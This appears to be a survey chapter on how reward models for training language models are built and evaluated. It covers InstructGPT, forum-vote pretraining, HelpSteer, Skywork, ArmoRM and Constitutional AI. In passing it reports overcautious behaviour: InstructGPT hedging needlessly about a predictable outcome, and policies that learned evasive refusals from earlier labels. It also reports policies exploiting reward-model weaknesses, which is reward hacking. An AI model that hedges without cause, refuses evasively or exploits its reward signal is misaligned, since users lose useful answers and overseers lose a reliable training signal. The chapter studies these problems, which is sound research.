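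The drawback of a single reward model is that a preference that is reasonable for one kind of request can make answers to another worse. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. OpenAI suspects that its labellers tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned to do the same.

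### InstructGPT's single reward model

OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six comparisons, because the best beats three others, the second beats two and the third beats one. A ranking of nine gives 36. Ranking uses a labeller's reading time efficiently, although the 36 comparisons are not independent judgements.

At first, the team shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model was training on the same text up to eight times. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, with this loss:

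loss for one prompt = average of −ln P(higher-ranked response preferred), over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs

K is the number of responses. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the comparisons in a ranking so that a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four. Handling a prompt's comparisons together also saves computation, because the model processes each response once rather than once per comparison.

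OpenAI trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could have predicted labellers' choices better, but training was less stable and reinforcement learning required much more compute. Stability mattered because OpenAI also used the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function, a network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. In early experiments, reward models with 6 billion parameters trained reliably and produced equally strong policies.

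OpenAI tested whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people. It split its labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

The small drop is good evidence that the reward model generalised across OpenAI's labellers. But those labellers were fairly uniform, because OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings. The experiment also kept the mix of tasks the same, so it did not test how the reward model would handle a new kind of request.

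An overall accuracy figure can hide failures on rare requests too. Suppose a reward model is right 72% of the time in every category, and then its accuracy on extraction drops to 50%, the same as guessing. If extraction accounts for 1.9% of the comparisons, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

### The cost of fresh comparisons

OpenAI called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task. Its summary project had used nearly 65,000 human comparisons for one task.

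In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tested a cheaper source of data, the millions of judgements that people had already made on websites for their own reasons. They trained reward models first on these judgements, a stage they called preference model pretraining, and then on a much smaller set of comparisons for the target task.

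The data came from three sources:

- **Stack Exchange**, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers. Each answer scored log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked the question had accepted it. An answer with 15 upvotes therefore scores 4 and beats an accepted answer with 3 upvotes, which scores 3. Answers with negative votes scored −1, and the team did not pair answers with equal scores.
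- **Reddit** supplied 1.1 million pairs of discussions that differed only in the last comment. The comment with more upvotes counted as better.
- **Wikipedia** supplied 1.4 million pairs of passages from before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. The restored version counted as better.

The team then converted each ranking into good and bad labels. If answer A had beaten answer B, they trained the reward model on two new comparisons, in which "GOOD" followed by A beat "BAD" followed by A, and "BAD" followed by B beat "GOOD" followed by B. The model therefore learned to judge whether a label suited a text rather than which of two texts ranked higher.

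Compared with pretraining on the original rankings, this raised accuracy on later tasks by an average of about five percentage points with 500 comparisons for the new task and by two points with 5,000. The improvement surprised some of the researchers, since the method seems to discard useful information. The researchers' explanation is that a detailed ranking of Stack Exchange answers is partly wrong for other tasks, so the model has to unlearn it.

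The researchers tested the explanation with an artificial task unrelated to language. They put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order, then pretrained models on versions of that order with different numbers of symbols swapped. Models pretrained on versions with more swaps needed more examples to learn the original order, and with enough swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on labels that marked the top half of the symbols good and the bottom half bad worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled order. Converting rankings to labels therefore gives up some of the benefit of pretraining when the pretraining and final tasks rank things alike, but limits the damage when they don't.

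Pretraining also had to include ordinary language modelling, in which the model learned to predict the text of the better example. Without it, preference pretraining helped when there were very few comparisons for the new task, but did worse than no pretraining as the number of comparisons grew. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to pick the better example relies on superficial clues such as length.

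The team tested the method on OpenAI's summary comparisons, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 comparisons for the new task, pretraining clearly improved average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, large models still benefited, though less. Summaries have little in common with the vandalised encyclopaedia pages and programming questions used in pretraining, so these results are good evidence that some of what a reward model learns carries over between tasks. Anthropic used the same pretraining for its 2022 dialogue models.

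But the method still requires some new comparisons, though fewer. Askell and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task and tested it on more examples of that task, so they showed that reward models can share a starting point, but not that one finished model can judge everything. *WorldPM* (2025) similarly criticizes the 2021 tests as limited to small datasets and familiar material. Its own experiments used up to 800,000 human comparisons for fine-tuning. Of the forums it examined, Stack Exchange again proved useful, with the best transfer to other domains.

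Writers surveying the field later added reuse to the argument about cost. Wu (2025) observes in *Sailing by the Stars* that human feedback may not scale easily across tasks, and that developers can reuse a trained reward model on several tasks, while hand-written rules usually fit only one. Wu also points out that reward models first need expensive preference data. Reuse saves money only if the scores are accurate on the new task, and checking that takes some new judgements.

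### Whether a new skill harms the old ones

The large reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on both dialogue and summary comparisons lost no accuracy on either. A loss would have given developers less reason to combine tasks. To combine the two datasets, the team rewrote the summary data as conversations in which a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, and the assistant provides one.

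The team concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was unusual and that developers had no reason to keep training for specialised skills separate.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a large reward model has enough capacity to judge both tasks. Every summary request used the same wording, so the model could easily distinguish the tasks and apply a different standard to each. The two standards also rarely conflict, since a clear and accurate summary is a helpful reply. The experiment doesn't show that every pair of tasks is compatible, and the same paper's results on helpfulness and harmlessness are a counterexample.

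Anthropic also used its dialogue reward models to train policies that had already trained heavily on computer code. The workers' comparisons contained hardly any code, so this tested whether training for good conversation would damage a skill that the reward model had not learned to judge. The smaller policies became worse at writing short programs. The larger ones became slightly better, though adding a few examples to the prompt worked slightly better than the reinforcement learning.

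InstructGPT's results were less encouraging, because reinforcement learning on customers' requests made the policy worse at several established tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing in more training on ordinary text, but the policy still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully solve the problem either.

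More recent experiments have measured these side effects directly. *CARE-RL* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after reinforcement learning on one kind of task at a time.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Chat | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Following instructions | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |

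Each kind of training raised the score for its own skill by 7 to 10 points. Most of the other scores fell by about a point, although chat training helped with following instructions. Training in stages, first on instructions, then on chat, then on mathematics, added to the losses, and the model ended up losing about a fifth of its original gain in following instructions. The paper's own training method avoided most of these losses. It beat the specialised runs on mathematics and chat and came within half a point on instructions, so the conflict between skills was not a fixed limit of the model.

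An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a policy trained only on mathematics with one trained on several subjects, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The multi-subject policy did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three.

These experiments are about policies, and a policy can lose a skill even if every reward it receives is accurate. They therefore qualify the claim that skills can be combined without loss, but they do not show that a shared reward model causes the loss.

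*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests the choice of reward more directly, because it varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers. But rewards from checking answers brought only limited improvement on open-ended requests, whatever the prompts, and further gains required a reward model. This is a good argument for a reward model that can judge open-ended requests, at least for the small models in the study, which answered in a single turn without extended reasoning.

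### How narrow reward models handle unfamiliar material

Researchers often cite Meta's Llama 2 paper as evidence that narrow reward models transfer badly. Touvron and colleagues tested two public reward models alongside their own. One, SteamSHP-XL, came from the Stanford researchers behind SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit answers. The other came from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build a chatbot. The table shows how often each model's preference matched the human choice.

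| Test comparisons | SteamSHP-XL | Open Assistant | Meta's helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 52.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| Meta, safety | 43.8% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 34.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 54.7% | 71.7% | 75.5% |
| Stanford, SHP | 75.7% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Average given in the paper | 55.3% | 63.0% | 70.6% |

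(A simple average of the six rows gives slightly different figures: 54.7%, 61.7% and 70.8%.)

SteamSHP-XL illustrates why developers wanted reward models to judge a wider range of text. It picked the preferred response three-quarters of the time on the Stanford data, but its accuracy on summaries was close to chance. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it picked the wrong reply about two times in three, which is what a model that simply rewards helpful answers would do.

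The comparison with Meta's model is much less informative, because the models differed in many ways besides breadth. Meta built on a newer and much larger language model and had over a million comparisons of its own. It also trained on public data from the same sources as the last four tests, so its model had already seen similar data. Touvron and colleagues warn that only their models had trained on Meta's data. Open Assistant's model was also not designed to be narrow, since the project wanted a general chatbot.

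Meta also asked GPT-4, a strong general language model with no special training for the task, to pick the better of two answers. It chose correctly 58.6% of the time on Meta's helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% on the safety ones, ahead of both outside reward models, which had been trained on human preferences. The outside models may therefore have struggled because their underlying language models were weak, not because their training comparisons were too narrow.

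Touvron and colleagues did not use the table to argue for general-purpose reward models. They used it to show that their own were good.

A controlled test would keep the language model and training method fixed and change only the material. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes such a test. A weaker model learns human preferences in one domain and labels more examples from it, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers then test the stronger model on other domains without training it on any examples from them. Testing this way separates a model that has learned something general about what people prefer from one that has learned the habits of a single dataset, even though both could do equally well on new examples from the original domain.

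How much transfer to expect depends on how different the domains are. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests several shifts. Moving from engineering to cookery questions on Reddit changes the subject but keeps the format. Moving from summaries of Reddit posts to news highlights also changes the writing style. A third test moves from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

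*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested two such changes on the Stanford data. Its method trains a reward model to ignore features that mark a text as belonging to one domain, and needs no human preferences from the new domain. The method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% in the move from English to three other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in the move from clean text to posts full of errors.

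Even before these improvements, the reward models did much better than guessing, so preferences learned in one setting were still partly useful in another. The results weaken the case for collecting broader comparisons, since a developer may be able to adapt a narrow reward model using only unlabelled text from the new domain. OpenAI's summary model had also transferred fairly well from Reddit posts to news articles. A change of language or subject seems to make a reward model somewhat less accurate, but a change in what counts as a good answer can make it systematically wrong.

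### Which reasons hold up

The variety of users' requests is the best-documented reason for the change. It justifies training on a wide range of prompts, but a developer could still split those prompts among several reward models. Good experimental evidence also supports the cost argument for large models, as long as the developer collects some comparisons for each important new task.

The evidence that one reward model can combine skills is good for dialogue and summaries but too limited to support a general rule. The weakest argument for broader reward models is that narrow ones fail on anything unfamiliar. Narrow models do fail badly when a new task reverses the standard they learned, but the Llama 2 comparison cannot isolate the effect of breadth in other cases.

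The change was also gradual. Anthropic chose to work on dialogue partly because almost any text task can be written as a conversation, with documents pasted in where necessary. Its helpfulness data therefore covered many subjects from the start, even though workers judged only helpfulness.

Meta began with public comparisons because it was still collecting its own. It kept them after finding that they did no harm, and it hoped they would make the reward model generalise better and leave the policy fewer weaknesses to exploit. Slightly more than half of its final 2.9 million comparisons came from outside the company. But Meta wanted its reward models to judge replies from Llama 2's chatbots rather than from language models in general, and it collected new comparisons each week as those chatbots changed.

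## Building a general-purpose reward model that returns a number

A scalar reward model returns only a score, with no written reasons. General-purpose versions work the same way as the early summary and dialogue models, and building one takes up to seven steps. Developers choose prompts, collect responses from a variety of models, decide who will judge them and by what criteria, filter the judgements, choose a base model and fit it. If the judges rated several qualities, developers must also combine the ratings into one score.

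Projects differ most in their data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate responses to a wide range of instructions. Nvidia paid people to rate separate qualities of responses for *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), it asked people which response was better overall. Skywork AI selected comparisons from existing public datasets for *Skywork-Reward* (2024), and did so on a much larger scale for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba's *WorldPM* used votes on internet forums.

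| Dataset | Size | Who judged the responses |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 pairs | About 1,000 people in the United States |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | About 80,000 pairs | The people and language models behind earlier datasets |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
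| WorldPM (2025) | 15 million pairs | Users of Stack Exchange |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 26 million pairs | As for Skywork-Reward, with new checks by people and language models |

### Choosing prompts and responses

Cui and colleagues drew prompts from six public datasets to cover four abilities: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For example, some prompts were questions based on a false premise.

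For HelpSteer2, Nvidia took more than 95% of the prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The team sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, drew equally from each, and gave the most complex prompts double weight. It removed prompts that involved code or languages other than English because its annotators could not judge them. HelpSteer3-Preference includes both, and Nvidia required its annotators to have work experience to judge code, fluency to judge any of the 13 other languages, and a relevant degree to judge science questions.

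The responses need variety too. If one model writes most of the good responses, a reward model can learn to recognise that model's style instead of good answers. Cui and colleagues therefore used 17 models and picked four at random for each prompt. The 17 included several sizes from the same family, which tend to write alike but differ in ability. The original HelpSteer took all four responses to a prompt from a single model, while each pair in HelpSteer2 came from two different sources.

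### Ratings from GPT-4

GPT-4 rated each UltraFeedback response from 1 to 5 on each of the four abilities, following a written description of what each score meant. It rated all four responses to a prompt together, so that it would apply the same standard to each, and it had to give reasons for its scores.

To check GPT-4's ratings, Cui and colleagues asked three people to judge 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with each person about 60% of the time, which is about as often as the people agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Ties were allowed, so guessing would give 33%.

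The team then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, on these ratings alone. It matched human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four test sets. Adding human comparisons from Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but three of the four test sets came from the same sources. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%, so the human data had mostly taught the reward model patterns specific to the datasets it came from.

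Wang and colleagues at Nvidia object that GPT-4's own accuracy limits the quality of data like this. They put that accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons with known better answers. They add that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own writing, and that OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of its output. A reward model can still be more accurate than its labeller, because training can average out some of the labeller's random mistakes, though not a consistent preference for one style. ArmoRM, a reward model that learned partly from GPT-4's ratings, scored about 91% on RewardBench.

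### Ratings from people

HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped any prompt on which people still disagreed by more than two points. In all, it threw away about half of the annotations.

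Agreement on helpfulness started at 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.71. The final filtering raised it to 0.79, but this increase is little evidence of better annotation, since removing disagreements always raises agreement.

Careful labelling seems to have mattered far more than the amount of data. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of four human-labelled datasets and tested each copy on RewardBench.

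| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer (2023) | 66.1% |

HH-RLHF has about 15 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. The comparison somewhat favours HelpSteer2, because the team chose the training settings using HelpSteer2 and reused them for the other datasets. The responses in HelpSteer2 also came from newer and better models, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of careful labelling.

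Some of the five ratings overlap. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so annotators rarely called an answer helpful unless they also thought it was correct. Helpfulness had almost no correlation with verbosity (0.06), which should make a reward model trained on these ratings less likely to favour long answers.

The criteria can also make a reward model worse at a task it was trained on. HelpSteer3-Preference told its programmers to consider whether code worked, had enough comments and followed good style. A reward model trained only on their choices picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark that measures only correctness. One trained on general, science and coding comparisons scored 66.7%. The programmers' choices may still be a good guide to code that other people have to maintain.

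A model trained only on the comparisons in other languages did best on another benchmark, RM-Bench, even though the benchmark is in English. It was misled much less by length, losing 6 percentage points of accuracy when wrong answers were made longer, compared with 25 for the model trained on English data. But the English model was clearly better as a reward for training a policy. It raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the other model raised it to 69.8.

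### Filtering millions of comparisons

The first Skywork-Reward models were trained on about 80,000 pairs, selected from datasets that included HelpSteer2. They were among the best open reward models of late 2024. By mid-2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built on a Skywork model or trained on very similar data.

For the second version, Skywork gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. The first stage covered about one million of them over eight rounds. People checked a small set of pairs, using search engines to verify facts and language models to run code. Other language models labelled many more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones.

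Each round then concentrated on the reward model's weaknesses. For every human-checked pair, the team noted p, the probability that the reward model gave to the right answer, and used it to decide how many similar pairs to label next:

number of similar pairs = 8, if p ≤ 0.5

number of similar pairs = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise

A pair that the model got wrong therefore led to eight new pairs. A pair that it got right led to four new pairs if its probability was 0.6, and to one if it was 0.95.

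The second stage covered the remaining millions of pairs without human labour. The team kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. Together, the two stages kept 26 million pairs. This kind of filter may also discard sound preferences that the reward models have not yet learned.

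Liu and colleagues tested how much each part of the process contributed. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. A model trained on just 290,000 pairs from an early version of the filtered data beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size.

Human checking mattered most. In a test of the first round, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models filtered the data without human examples, and by 2.3 when people filtered it. But people needed good tools and instructions. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt required, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well.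 The researchers acknowledge that the language models that did the filtering may have been too weak, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

The best of the main models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The first version's model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1, averaged 69.1%, and the best competing open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. An experimental model that also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6%, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

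These results made Skywork-Reward-V2 the leading family of open scalar reward models in July 2025, although its scores were uneven across skills. They do not establish which scalar model leads in late 2026, and public rankings omit large developers' private reward models.

### Learning from forum votes

WorldPM scaled up preference model pretraining, which Anthropic had tried in 2021. Its researchers paired answers to the same Stack Exchange question and treated the answer with more net votes as better. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million such pairs.

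The subject of the questions mattered surprisingly little. In a trial with 800,000 pairs, a model trained only on the mathematics forum scored 83.3% on RewardBench, and one trained on all of Stack Exchange scored 84.4%. Both did better than models trained on Reddit (77.0%) or Quora (69.0%). People who vote on mathematical answers apparently reward some of the same qualities as people who judge chatbots.

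As the number of votes grew, all the models got steadily better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off the subject. On questions with a known answer, the largest model improved on every test, while the smallest did not improve. On tests of people's general preferences, no model clearly improved.

Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, the model was right on about 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group rose slowly during training, so the model came to depend less on length. Some preference tests give higher scores to models that favour longer answers, and a model that has stopped doing so scores lower on them.

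Training on forum votes helps most when a developer has few human or AI preference comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on such comparisons, with and without the forum training. With about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, forum training raised accuracy on RM-Bench's coding questions from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons from another collection, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%, and several other scores fell slightly.

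### Choosing a base model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that scalar reward models typically have 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and that larger ones usually generalise better. Nvidia's results fit this. With the same HelpSteer2 data, a 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% on RewardBench and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8%. But good data can make up for a large difference in size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model from Skywork's second version had a higher average score than the best earlier model with 70 billion.

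The base model also affects which answers a reward model scores highly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. This way, the researchers didn't have to guess in advance which answers might be revealing.

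One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". The researchers found that reward models gave unduly low scores to some words for groups of people, including Black people and Jews. They suggest this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness, because such words often appear in offensive text in the training data.

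A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference with word lists that psychologists had sorted by meaning. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The team gave ten public reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and recorded how highly each model ranked the words.

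Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and words of communion lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect the models' values. The two groups' averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43), which the researchers call a medium effect.

Those ten models differed in their training data as well as their base models. The team therefore trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) with identical data and settings, and the same difference appeared. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset, more data made the gap smaller, and roughly 100,000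 pairs largely removed it. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others even with that much data.

The difference existed before any preference training. When the team gave the original language models the same questions, Llama assigned more probability to words about agency, and Gemma to words about communion.

This is strong evidence that reward models inherit some preferences from their base models. It is weaker evidence about what happens to a chatbot, because the experiments scored single words and did not train policies. Most preference data has little to do with love or freedom, so training may change preferences about them least. A developer can run the one-word test with little compute before choosing a base model, and should not expect a small set of comparisons to override the preferences it measures.

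### Fitting the model

Developers who have comparisons normally use the Bradley–Terry loss. Those who have ratings can train the model to predict them by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the human rating. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2, with one output for each of five qualities. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a predicted rating of 3 means roughly the same thing for every prompt.

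Ratings also preserve information that comparisons lose. If one pair of responses is rated 1 and 5, and another is rated 2 and 3, converting the ratings to comparisons records only that the second response in each pair was rated higher.

The choice of loss probably matters less than the data. Liu and colleagues compared Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter reward model with several that other teams had derived from it by changing the loss. None had a better average score than the original, though the researchers caution that the comparison covers only one family of models.

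### Turning several qualities into one number

The simplest way to combine several predicted qualities is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Nvidia's team used this one for HelpSteer2:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The team gave complexity and verbosity no weight. It chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, so they may suit that benchmark better than they suit real requests.

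*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which adjusts the weight given to each objective to fit the prompt. The rationale is that safety should count for a lot when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and for very little when a student wants help with algebra.

Suppose one user asks for a poem about a late train and another asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Each request gets two responses, one vivid but factually wrong and the other accurate but plain. For simplicity, suppose the ratings are the same for both requests. The vivid response gets 1 for correctness and 4 for originality, and the plain one gets 4 for correctness and 2 for originality.

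| Request and weights | Vivid response | Plain response |
|---|---|---|
| Either request, fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Poem, 0.2 for correctness and 0.8 for originality | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical question, 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for originality | 1.3 | 3.8 |

With equal weights, the plain response wins both times, which is right for the medicine request but wrong for the poem. Other fixed weights would not help, because the ratings are the same for both requests, so any fixed rule must choose the same kind of response for both.

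ArmoRM predicts 19 qualities, using ratings from eight datasets. A small network reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. Most of the qualities were correlated with verbosity, so a weighted sum would have favoured long answers. The team therefore corrected each score first:

corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

The team chose a separate λ for each quality so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity across a large reference dataset. The final reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. The team trained the weighting network on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and left the rest of the model unchanged.

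On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model the team built it on and 89.3% for Nvidia's model, which was more than 40 times as large as ArmoRM. These figures include an extra group of older tests, so they are lower than the RewardBench scores above. The result shows that the whole design worked well on that benchmark, but not how much the changing weights contributed, because the team did not report a version with the same 19 scores and fixed weights.

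Fixed weights are also less rigid in practice than in the example. People who rate a poem's overall helpfulness already consider what a poem is for, so their ratings include some of the adjustment before anyone applies a weight. Weights that change with the prompt make a reward model harder to describe. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, points out that no single summary of what ArmoRM rewards holds for every prompt. A developer who wants to know whether ArmoRM undervalues safety has to check many kinds of request.

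### What the number hides, and when it is enough

An accurate but dull answer and a lively but wrong one could both score 2.5. If the average score rises during training, the developer can't tell from the number whether answers became more accurate or just longer. Models such as ArmoRM reduce this problem because the developer can look at the separate scores before the model combines them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a reward model trained on it may favor those qualities even where they are irrelevant. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question might then get three polite paragraphs, and the score would not show that anything was wrong.

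A smaller problem with the Bradley–Terry model is that it can't represent a judge who thinks two responses are equally good. Equal scores mean only that each response has a 50% chance of winning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ties among the model's limitations. Nvidia's team left tied pairs out of the data it used to train its reward model for HelpSteer3-Preference.

The main advantage of returning a single number is that it takes little computation. A scalar model processes the prompt and response once, which takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. A model that writes an assessment first may generate hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold, and their models that write assessments scored one or two percentage points higher than their best scalar models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

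That makes a scalar model the sensible choice for everyday requests in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which can need millions of scores. It is a poor choice for a few important decisions, or for difficult mathematics and code, where finding the mistake takes several steps of reasoning. Developers can also use a scalar model to reduce the number of cases a slower judge has to handle. In one part of its filtering, Skywork kept the existing labels that matched the reward model's scores and used language models to judge only the rest.

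## Building a general-purpose reward model that writes its reasons

A scalar reward model learns its standard for judging answers from labels, so changing the standard requires new labels and retraining. A generative reward model can take its standard from text instead. A developer can tell it to judge one answer for accuracy and the next for rhyme, or train it to write suitable criteria for each prompt. The model then writes an assessment that ends in a score or a choice between answers.

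Developers still need labels to train such a judge and to check its decisions. The judge mainly learns from the labels how to apply a standard well. The standard itself can change from one prompt to the next, depending on the text the judge is given.

### Written principles for harmlessness

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used written standards for harmlessness only. It replaced crowdworkers' choices between replies with a language model's, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each comparison. The model read the conversation, the principle and two replies, labelled A and B. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

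The team recorded the probabilities the model gave to A and B, and trained the reward model to predict them. If the model gave A 70%, the target was 70%. This worked much better than rounding every label to 0 or 1. When the team asked the model to reason before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and policies learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% fixed much of this.

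Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained an ordinary scalar reward model on both. The principles shaped the reward model's training labels but were not part of its input. Changing a principle therefore still meant relabelling the data and retraining the model, though the new labels required only computing time.

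Part of the motive was transparency, since people can read 16 principles and object to one more easily than they can work out what behavior tens of thousands of labels encourage. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles ad hoc, for research. When they trained policies for too long, the replies became harsh or full of stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the team judged this only by reading samples.

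Crowdworkers found the new policies less harmful than equally helpful policies trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new policies almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison somewhat favored the new policies, because the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, whose workers had tended to reward evasion, while the workers comparing the finished policies were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one. Some of the improvement probably came from a better definition of a good refusal.

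### One labeller with three sets of instructions

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human and AI labels on the same data for three tasks, which Constitutional AI had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It had no special training for any of the tasks, and only its instructions changed between them.

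For each task, the team trained one scalar reward model on the AI labels and another on the original human labels. It then trained a small policy against each and asked people to judge the results.

| People's judgements | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
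| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

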